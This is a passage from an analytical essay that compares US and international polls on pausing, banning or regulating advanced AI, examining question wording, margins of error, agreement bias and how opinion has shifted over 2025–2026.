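Agreement bias could also explain more of this result than of Verasight's results on testing. If a third of the sample agreed automatically, only half of the rest would need to sincerely support the pause for the total to reach 67%. That much automatic agreement is unlikely, but much more likely than the 78% needed to explain away the support for publishing safety tests.

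Two months later, the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, recruiting them by text message and from an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The reported margin of error, 2.2 points, is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people, so it makes no allowance for weighting and the real uncertainty is larger.

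Respondents received more information than in most polls, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions they read. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled professionals across many fields. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Both descriptions mentioned that supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. The one for superhuman AI added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could alarm a reader who had never heard the claim.

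Respondents then rated whether possible benefits were good reasons to develop each kind of AI, and whether possible risks were good reasons not to. For superhuman AI, 67% thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to. Some of them probably doubted that the danger was real, and others may have been confused by having to call a terrible outcome a "good reason".

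The survey let people rate each approach separately, so they could support several. Since 73% supported slow development and 64% an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both. A company can't do both at once, but a respondent may sensibly think that either would be better than carrying on as now. Some combinations are harder to defend. Among respondents who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. The 64% therefore measures how many people find a pause acceptable, not how many like it best.

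### Stopping as one option among several

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked adults which of four options came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those interviewed, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The other 23% picked one of the remaining two options or gave no answer. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between slowing and stopping.

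Quinnipiac's total for slowing or stopping, 77%, is 13 points higher than the share who thought AI was developing too fast in the AP-NORC survey, although both pollsters interviewed people in the same week. Sampling error would explain only four or five points of the gap. The rest may come from the purpose Quinnipiac's options gave for a slowdown, which Claims Journal describes as a better understanding of the safety risks, since the AP-NORC question gave no purpose. People can also think the pace so far has been about right but want companies to take more care with what they build next.

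In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern. Only 30% chose to stop development, so at least 8% of the sample were very concerned but did not choose a stop. They may have thought that a slowdown would be enough, or that a stop would never work.

Competition with China is one possible reason. According to Claims Journal, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least 46% of the sample must have both thought this and wanted American companies to slow down or stop. The question on pace was about companies in the United States and did not mention what Chinese companies would do. Respondents who assumed that China would slow down too could consistently hold both views.

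The 73% who were at least somewhat concerned about survival also had a low bar to clear, because people can easily be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. YouGov's late-May poll set a much higher bar. It included a statement, adapted from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anyone created a superintelligence, it would kill the whole human race. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The September warnings may have raised concern between the two polls, but the gap of about 50 points mostly reflects the difference between worrying about a danger and believing that it is certain.

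When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. Stopping development would keep more capable models from people who would misuse them, but it would not address the misuse of existing models. Respondents also expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, by 53% to 34%, little changed from March.

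CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published about a week before the Quinnipiac interviews, similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about what AI could do for science.

### Why two thirds accept a pause and fewer than a third choose to stop

A poll that asks about a single proposal counts everyone who would accept it, including people who would choose something else from a list. Someone whose first choice is a slowdown may well say yes to a pause if the pollster mentions nothing else, because a pause is closer to what they want than business as usual.

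A simple calculation shows how far this can explain the difference. Suppose that everyone who would choose to stop also supports a pause, along with a fraction f of the people who would choose to slow down, and nobody else. Then:

support for a pause = share who choose to stop + f × share who choose to slow down

If f is the fraction of people preferring a slowdown who would also accept a pause, Quinnipiac's shares and Verasight's result give 0.67 = 0.30 + f × 0.47, so f is about 0.79. The Future of Life Institute's 64% gives an f of about 0.72. The results are therefore consistent if around three quarters of the people who prefer a slowdown would also accept a pause. If 10% of Verasight's sample had agreed automatically, f would fall to about 0.71. If f were zero, 53% of the sample must have agreed automatically, which is hard to believe.

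The calculation treats the questions as if pollsters had asked them at the same time about the same thing, which they did not. Quinnipiac's interviews took place about a year after the other two surveys and shortly after a run of alarming news. That news should have made stopping more popular, if it had any effect, so the difference in dates probably makes the gap look smaller than it would otherwise be. The proposals themselves also differed:

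| Survey | What would stop | Until when | How people answered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | systems that can outperform humans at most tasks | stronger regulations are in place | for or against | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | advanced AI | proof of safety | rated alongside other approaches | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | expert-level AI | proof that it is safe and controllable | one choice from a list | 40%, plus 17% for never |
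| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | superhuman AI | proof that it is safe and controllable | one choice from a list | about 34%, plus 30% for never |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | powerful AI systems | someone can evaluate their safety | one choice from four | 30% |

The conditions would lead to very different pauses. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law, even if researchers had learned nothing new about controlling the systems. A pause until AI is proven safe could last for decades, because experts do not agree on what would count as proof, and it would be permanent if "proven" were read strictly. Quinnipiac's condition is the easiest to meet as worded, because it requires only a way of evaluating safety. Work could resume even if the evaluation went badly, though few people will have read the condition that way.

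The condition that would be easiest to meet attracted the least support. If respondents had weighed the conditions closely, it should have attracted the most, at least from people who were worried about a permanent halt. Verasight and the Future of Life Institute also got almost the same result with conditions that have little in common. Most people were probably reacting to the general idea of waiting until somebody has dealt with the danger. A government that wanted to carry out their wishes would have to decide what "dealt with" means, and these polls contain little evidence about that.

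Support for a halt seems to depend more on which systems it would cover than on whether the question offers a list of options. In the Future of Life Institute's two list questions, majorities of 57% and 64% said advanced AI should be developed only once it is safe, or never, so offering a list doesn't always reduce support for a halt to a minority. The Institute asked about expert-level and superhuman systems that companies hoped to build, and halting those would not take away any AI that people use today. The "powerful AI systems" in Quinnipiac's question could include the next version of a chatbot the respondent already uses. The wording of the answers probably played a part as well. "Develop it only once it is safe" sounds less drastic than "stop", although both could require a company to halt the same project.

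### What each figure supports

The polls on pace are good evidence that roughly two thirds of Americans are uncomfortable with how fast AI is moving, but they can't show what people want done about it. Quinnipiac's 77% is a better figure for that, as long as it is reported as the combined share for "slow down or stop". Most of the 77% chose slowing down, so a headline saying that three quarters of Americans want to stop AI would be false.

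The 64% and 67% results show that a majority would accept a conditional pause, at least before hearing the arguments against it. Campaigners can fairly say that two thirds support a pause "until stronger regulations are in place", or "until it is proven safe", if they include the condition and the date. They can't say that two thirds prefer a pause to a slowdown. Similarly, opponents can't infer from the 30% who think stopping is the best of four options that the other 70% would oppose a pause if a government proposed one.

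In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% support an immediate pause on advanced AI. A separate result, also 64%, combines people who would never develop superhuman AI with people who would wait until it is safe and controllable. The Institute highlights in its summary that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", which is the share who would develop the technology as quickly as possible. In Bryson Gillette's report, 17% favour developing expert-level AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and normal business is arguably a fairer description of the status quo.

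Support for a permanent ban is much lower than support for a pause. The clearest figures are that 30% of respondents think superhuman AI should never be developed and 17% think the same of expert-level AI. Poll results on a "ban" can refer to something weaker than a permanent ban, such as the AI Policy Institute's conditional "ban".

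## How answers change with the alternatives, the wording and the cost

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, respondents were offered a "ban" that would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. They preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but in the next question they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%.

### The same ban with two different results

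The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about three policies, two at a time. One was "no regulation", under which developers would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Another was mandatory standards, which would require developers to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced models, and the third was the ban. Later in the questionnaire, the Institute asked in the same way about three policies on local data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI.

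| Choice | More popular option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | standards, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or ban | standards, 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | ban, 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Data centres with AI rules or without | with rules, 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No data centres or data centres without AI rules | no data centres, 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Data centres with AI rules or no data centres | with rules, 47% | 38% | 15% |

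A voter who likes standards best, the ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other without changing their mind. We can check how common this was, because the same 1,007 people answered all three questions, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the results down by group. Suppose that everyone who chose the ban over standards also chose it over no regulation. They would account for 21 of the ban's 63 points, which leaves:

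63% − 21% = 42%

At least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, though some of them were unsure between the ban and standards. At least 29% (63% + 66% − 100%) preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation.

Confused respondents would sometimes give circular answers, such as preferring the ban to no regulation, no regulation to standards, and standards to the ban. At most 8% can have given those three answers, because only 8% chose no regulation over standards. Giving the reverse of all three answers is also circular, and requires choosing no regulation over the ban, which 17% did. So at most a quarter of the sample can have given circular answers, and the true share is probably much lower, because these respondents would also have had to make the other two choices.

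The 63% therefore mostly measures how much people dislike having no rules. The AI Policy Institute interprets it the same way.

The 63% who chose the ban over no regulation is close to the 67% who favoured a pause in the Verasight survey, so offering no regulation as the alternative seems to have much the same effect as asking about a halt on its own. The 21% who chose the ban over standards is a better guide to how many people would make a halt their first choice, and it is fairly close to the 30% who chose to stop development in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll.

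### Limits of the wording, the panel and the sponsor

The Institute's report says these three questions present regulation together with the counterargument, but the questionnaire includes no counterargument in any of them. Respondents read that standards would guard against bioweapons and loss of control, but not that standards might have drawbacks. The no-regulation option is also described unattractively, with users held responsible for illegal activity and no new requirements for producers. Both features probably raised the 78% figure. They matter less for the choice between standards and the ban, since both are presented as ways to provide safety.

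The word "ban" may have put off some people who would have accepted the same policy if it had been called a pause. But respondents had already read about mandatory standards when they reached the two questions on the ban, and some may have chosen the ban over no regulation because it was the closest option to the standards they had just picked.

An error of about six points, the average for an opt-in panel, could reverse the nine-point lead of regulated data centres over no data centres, but not any of the three results on AI development.

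The sponsor's interest is harder to allow for. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* quotes the Institute's executive director, Daniel Colson, describing the measures it polls on as "core policy asks". The article reports on the Institute's January 2025 survey of 1,228 people. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, and standards to no regulation by 73% to 7%. The standards in that survey were stricter, requiring a government board to approve each advanced model before release. The results suggest that the preference for standards over no regulation doesn't depend on one sample or one version of the rules, but the same organisation designed both surveys.

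### What AI rules do for data centres

Support for keeping data centres out of the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with AI rules. At least 19% of the sample therefore chose to keep them out only when the alternative had no such rules. The Institute presents this as a parallel to the ban on more powerful AI, but support for that ban fell by 42 points, compared with 19 for the ban on data centres.

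The difference makes sense if many opponents of data centres object to the buildings rather than the software, because safety requirements for AI would do nothing about noise or electricity bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 14% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. The regulated option also included help for workers, such as retraining, so some of the people it won over may have cared more about jobs than about dangerous capabilities.

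### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Five of the questions were forced choices. In the other three, respondents read an argument from each side and then supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Oversight option | What respondents weighed it against | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | no regulation | 78% | 8% |
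| A law requiring developers to run safety tests before release | argument about slower innovation and government control | 71% | 13% |
| More active federal review | helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, compared to that for new drugs | companies' own tests, with government acting after problems | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
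| A formal safety review process | argument about red tape, slower innovation and official control | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Testing by government experts | argument about government influence and slower development | 59% | 23% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the alternative was voluntary review, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary review. At least 14% of the sample therefore chose voluntary review but did not choose no regulation over standards. These people may hold the coherent view that developers should have legal duties but not need the government's permission for each release. The 65% is better evidence than the 78% of whether people want a safeguard to be binding, because governments and companies actually use voluntary review.

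Support was 12 points lower for testing by government experts than for a law requiring developers to run the tests. The two questions differ in other ways, but both refer to bad actors or weapons and include a warning about slower progress. Some people may distrust the government as a tester, which would fit Gallup's 2025 finding that far more people wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it.

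According to the Institute's summary, a majority prefers binding oversight across all framings, parties, age groups and genders. The crosstabs show exceptions among young voters. Of the 215 respondents aged 18 to 34, 44% supported a formal safety review and 35% opposed it, while 46% supported the law on safety tests and 32% opposed it. Among the 185 Black respondents, government-led and company-led standards were nearly tied at 41% and 40%. The margin of error for groups this small is about 9 or 10 points, so a narrow majority is still possible in each case. But 74% of voters aged 65 and over supported a formal review, and the 30-point gap between them and the young voters is too large to be due to chance.

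Support was highest, at 86%, for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, but the question didn't specify how the switch would work. The Institute's report distinguishes controls on the specialised chips that AI needs, controls on the model itself (such as cutting off customers' access), and physical control of a data centre's power and network. A respondent might picture a plug in a wall, whereas a law could require chip makers to make their products possible to disable remotely. The 86% is good evidence that people want humans to be able to stop AI, but it doesn't show support for any of these mechanisms.

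Similarly, 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. At least 61% of the sample agreed with this but did not choose the ban over standards. This may be partly because the ban would cover any AI more powerful than current systems, while the statement covered only AI that surpasses humans. Respondents could also agree with the statement without giving up another policy.

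### Safety against staying ahead of China

Opponents of strict AI rules in Washington often argue that the rules would let China overtake the United States. When Fox News tested this argument in a December 2025 poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over racing ahead of countries like China. The pollsters drew the 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

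The poll named staying ahead of China as a reason for speed, but voters who chose the careful approach might think the United States could be careful and still lead. Many of the 69% in the Quinnipiac poll who thought it important to stay ahead of China may well think this. A harder test would state that caution means falling behind. Change Research reported in February 2026 that voters put safety first even then, so the argument about China doesn't seem to change their preference, at least as a general priority.

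Age patterns suggest that the alternative affects who chooses safety, even when the total stays the same. In December, voters under 30 were more likely to favour the careful approach than those aged 65 and over. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Again 80% chose safety, but Balara reports 66% among voters under 30 and 88% among the oldest group. Younger voters may have favoured the careful approach in December because they worry less about China, not because they worry more about AI. If so, some of December's 80% reflects indifference to the race rather than a strong wish for safeguards.

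Rivalry with China can also increase support for restrictions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred to give developers freedom to innovate. Seventy percent supported requiring developers to protect their systems against foreign governments, even after reading that this could be costly and slow development. A voter who fears China might therefore oppose a slowdown but still support strict security rules for developers.

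Only thin majorities favour cooperation with other countries. The Institute's question about shared international safety standards presented opponents' arguments, including a warning that China would continue without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% were opposed. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. The limited support for cooperation matters particularly for a pause, because supporters who worry about China would probably want Chinese companies to pause too.

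### Costs that pollsters rarely name

The objections in the Institute's questions are about red tape, slower innovation, compliance costs for companies, government control and foreign competition. None of them includes what respondents would personally pay or lose. Someone with little sympathy for AI companies can easily accept a cost that appears to fall on them.

Pollsters could instead name drawbacks that would affect respondents directly, such as higher subscription fees or taxes to pay for testing, delays to medical treatments, or the loss of access that most customers experienced with Claude Mythos. Delays to medical treatments are probably the hardest of these to accept. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 24% for the effectiveness of government and 19% for the economy. The 2025 Axios Harris poll has come closest to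 testing this so far. It named delayed breakthroughs as the drawback of going slowly, but respondents could have taken "breakthroughs" to mean better chatbots as easily as new cancer drugs.

The University of Maryland's survey comes closer to a real debate because it gave respondents a briefing and opposing arguments. Majorities of both parties supported all five domestic proposals. According to the Program for Public Consultation, the survey's director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. Even this survey presented harm to innovation as the main drawback but gave no estimate of how much innovation people would lose. A pollster could tell some respondents that mandatory testing would delay a new cancer treatment by one year, tell others five years, and see where support for testing begins to fall.

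### What random assignment adds

Such a test would work only if people were randomly assigned a version. With enough people, the groups would be alike on average in age, politics, knowledge and everything else, measured or not. If their answers then differed by more than chance would explain, the version would have caused the difference. When separate polls disagree, as Quinnipiac's and Verasight's do on halting development, nobody can tell how much each difference between the polls contributed to the gap.

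The AI Policy Institute's methods note mentions split-sample experiments and refers readers to the eight oversight questions for the results. But the crosstabs list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each question, so the whole sample answered all eight. This design makes it possible to rank standards, a ban and no regulation, which requires each person's answers to all three pairings. However, people who have supported oversight once may support it again to seem consistent, so the range from 59% to 78% may understate how much the wording matters to someone who sees only one question.

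Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomised the features of the policy itself. In December 2025 the commercial panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. This was a conjoint experiment: respondents compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Chance determined three features of each proposal:

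- whether its purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would develop it
- whether it would apply at the national or international level

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Who developed the rules and the level at which they applied each made a difference of only about 3 points. Since every feature appeared equally often, the 12-point gap means that people chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals.

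These figures understate the preference for safety, because both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time. In those pairs the purpose couldn't affect the choice, and exactly half of the proposals won. If s is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then:

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × s

This gives an s of about 0.6, or a 60 to 40 split, which is far from the 80 to 20 that Fox News found. The preference was stronger in Britain, Germany and the United States than in the seven countries together, so the American figure should be somewhat higher. Respondents also had other features to weigh, and both proposals were forms of regulation, so choosing innovation did not mean giving up rules altogether. People who choose care over a race with China may focus less on safety alone when they are also choosing who writes the rules.

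Careless answers probably weakened the result a little. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question on news sources that told people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39% failed it. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. People also chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time. In the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, the more popular option comes second in all six pairings on AI development and data centres. If respondents saw the options in that order, it probably made the majorities smaller.

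The preference for government over company rules was less consistent. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all countries combined, the preference for government rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third blocks of questions than in the first. Since the average effect was only about 3 points, people probably had little preference at the start and developed one as they answered more questions. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, which fits the divided answers in the Fox News poll.

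The experiment did not vary how strict the rules would be, and none of the proposals included a pause, a ban or a required safety test. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not catastrophic risk in general. The results are strong evidence that a safety purpose makes a proposal more attractive in most of these countries, but they don't show whether people prefer standards to a ban.

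### Perceived risk and support for slowdowns and bans

Lundgren and Tallberg also found a stronger preference for safety among people who saw AI as risky. The study didn't randomly assign that view, so this finding is a correlation and doesn't establish cause. The same limit applies to an earlier American survey, the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) supplement. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used its data on 1,099 adults, who were surveyed through online panels between May and July 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause.

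The AIMS survey used three statements to measure support for slowing AI down and three more to measure support for bans, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The proposed bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing down and 4.71 for the bans, both modestly above the neutral point of 4. People who supported one usually supported the other.

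Bullock and colleagues then used regression to estimate how closely perceived risk and support for restrictions went together, holding constant other measured factors, including age, gender, income, education, politics and several kinds of trust. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown and 0.59 in support for bans. Each additional point on the seven-point risk scale went with about half a point more support for a slowdown and 0.6 points more support for bans.

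Those are large associations for a survey of this kind, but agreement bias may account for part of them. Agreeing with any of the statements about risk or bans meant more concern or more support, so a person who agrees with everything would score high on both. The slowdown scale contained one reversed statement, which opposed regulation that slows AI. If people had answered it in exactly the opposite way to the statement in favour, its average would have been 3.1, but it was 3.4, which suggests some agreement with both. The reversed statement may be one reason why perceived risk was less closely tied to support for slowdowns than to support for bans.

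On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.86), but they agreed that it might harm people in the United States (4.94) and future generations (5.07). Support for a ban in 2023 could therefore have come from worries that had little to do with catastrophe.

Trust in government had almost no simple correlation with support for a slowdown, but in the regression, people who trusted the government more were more supportive, by 0.16 standard deviations. Many people who trust the government also trust AI companies, and people who trusted the companies more tended to support a slowdown less. Among people who trust the companies equally, those who trust the government more are more supportive of government action. This is plausible, but it depends on which factors the researchers hold constant, and random assignment avoids that problem.

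### Testing the arguments themselves

Researchers can randomly assign what people read, but not what they believe about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited through the research platform Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages of articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

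Most participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems that either described the systems in human terms ("how they think") or avoided such language. This wording made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 read excerpts on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. The content of a text therefore seems to matter much more than whether it makes AI sound human, at least in texts of a few pages.

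Participants answered questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society, among other subjects. None of the questions covered whether the government should require tests or stop development. No participant read an equally forceful case for AI's benefits, so the study shows that a one-sided warning can change people's views but doesn't show which side would win a debate.

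The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when campaigns talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The centre and its co-authors tested messages, including some about jobs and children, on 1,063 respondents to find ones that mobilise people. A message about children's mental health could do that without giving people a firmer view on whether developers should test their models for bioweapons knowledge.

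## Whether the majorities have lasted

Experiments like these measure opinion minutes after people have read something. To find out whether an opinion lasts, a pollster has to ask a similar sample the same question in the same words months or years later. Comparing answers to different questions can't show this, because the six-point gap between YouGov's two differently worded polls on the pace of AI is as large as most of the changes below.

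Few pollsters have repeated a question on AI policy, and the repeated questions cover regulation in general or confidence in the people responsible for it. The University of Maryland's question about government tests for decision-making programs comes closest to covering a particular safeguard, and support for those tests was almost the same in March 2024 and August 2025. No pollster seems to have repeated a question about a pause or about testing for dangerous capabilities.

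### The public mood

Since 2023 Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Most people still choose "equal amounts" (52% in 2026), and only 9% think AI does more good.

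Adults under 30 began to turn against AI a year before the country as a whole did. The share of them who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Among all adults, it fell from 31% to 27%, still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

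The Quinnipiac University Poll asks a more personal question, about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share of adults expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who were undecided in 2025.

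The same thing happened when Quinnipiac asked whether the leaders of AI development represent respondents' interests. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. In both years, 5% felt represented.

### Support for regulation

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 74% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July.

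The third is Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers include several progressive strategists. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation in December 2025. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) put the share at 66% in October 2026, with 12% wanting less. The sponsor's politics matter less for the trend than for either figure alone, because any slant in the wording should affect both polls about equally.

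For two separate polls with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin of error on the change between them is:

margin on the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Quinnipiac's reported margin of error for March 2026, 3.3 points, includes the effect of weighting. Its margin for April 2025, 2.5 points, does not, and would be about 3.1 points with the same design effect. The margin of error on the change is therefore √(3.1² + 3.3²), or about 4.5 points. The table uses the same method for the other Quinnipiac comparison and for Navigator, and the Annenberg centre's own calculations for the two Annenberg questions.

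| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | 4.5 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | 4.8 |
| Annenberg: negative impact on the country | 41.9%, February–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 | −2.4 | 4.8 |
| Quinnipiac: government not doing enough to regulate | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | +5 | 4.5 |
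| Navigator: more regulation | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 | at least 4.4 |
| Annenberg: government has done too little | 65.4%, February–March 2026 | 67.9%, June–July 2026 | +2.5 | 4.7 |

Only the 11-point rise in expected harm is far outside its margin of error. Quinnipiac's rise on regulation is barely larger than chance would explain. Navigator's margin is based on an assumed sample of about 1,000 voters in each poll and doesn't account for weighting. If its weights were as unequal as the AI Policy Institute's, the margin would be about 6 points, the same size as the change. But all three pollsters found changes in the same direction, so a small rise in support for regulation is more likely than no change, and a fall is unlikely.

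The public's mood about AI has therefore changed more than its support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's polls over the same eleven months, the share expecting harm rose about twice as much as the share dissatisfied with the government's efforts. One reason may be that dissatisfaction was already high, leaving fewer people to persuade. Another is that people can want rules for a technology they like. In Navigator's October poll, 57% of those who love AI wanted more regulation of it. Support for regulation also doesn't seem to depend mainly on disliking AI, since it was not much lower in 2025, when Gallup found the public in a better mood.

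Some reported trends are too small to rely on. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes growing doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly, based on Fox News polls in which the share of confident voters fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. With a thousand respondents in each poll, the margin of error on that 3-point change would be more than 4 points.

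### A majority that did not last

Large majorities can disappear within a year. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that 65% of voters supported building data centres across the United States in March 2025 and 14% opposed it. By December, 45% supported it and 42% opposed it. Early in the year, most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their own communities. Then construction began in many places, and people learned about the disadvantages from local hearings and news reports.

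Opposition to local data centres kept growing in 2026. The share of adults against a new one in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In the same interviews, the same people hardly changed their answers on regulation. Since the survey detected the shift on data centres, an insensitive poll can't fully explain the small movement on regulation.

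Support for regulation has lasted through a period in which Americans heard a great deal about AI. It has not been tested the way data centres were, because no federal law yet requires developers to pass a safety test, so nobody has had to wait for a product or pay more for it because of one. Support for a pause has been tested even less, since people would notice a pause much more than a testing rule.

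### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Public opinion of AI had become more negative well before Jacob Coxon and others warned of catastrophe in September 2026. Quinnipiac had recorded its 11-point rise by March, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered the Bentley-Gallup results in late July.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's question on daily life gives the best comparison of opinion before and after the warnings, and expected harm hardly changed between March and late September. But someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work, so the question may have missed the effect. In March, 38% were very concerned about AI in general, and in September, 38% were very concerned about human survival. Because the questions differ, the matching figures are a coincidence and not evidence of stability.

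Navigator's six-point rise on regulation also occurred between a poll taken before the warnings and one taken after, but the two polls were ten months apart and don't show when in that period people changed their minds.

Attention rose much more clearly. Navigator regularly asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on:

- December 2025: 7% included AI
- August 2026: 11%
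- September 2026: 16%
- early October 2026: 21%

The share rose by four points in the eight months to August and by ten in the next two months. The warnings are an obvious explanation, but news of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers and the November election campaign probably contributed. This evidence suggests that the events of that autumn made AI a priority for more people, many of whom already wanted more regulation. No pollster asked the same question about a pause before and after these events, so it is unknown whether they also made people more willing to accept one.

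### Stable majorities and stable individuals

A majority can stay the same size while many of its members change. Suppose 650 of 1,000 people think the government has done too little about AI. Over the next few months, 120 of them change to another answer, and 120 of the other 350 change to "too little". Polls before and after would both show 65%, although 240 people, nearly a quarter, had switched. They would show the same if nobody had switched, so pollsters who interview different people each time can't tell the two cases apart.

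If the same 65% hold the view year after year, they will probably still hold it when opponents start campaigning against a law. But if people keep changing their answers, many supporters may be answering on impulse, and a well-funded campaign could change the balance of opinion.

A panel study solves the problem by interviewing the same people again. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 people in its first survey. Among them, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. This interval is narrower than the one for the two full samples because each person is compared with their own earlier answer.

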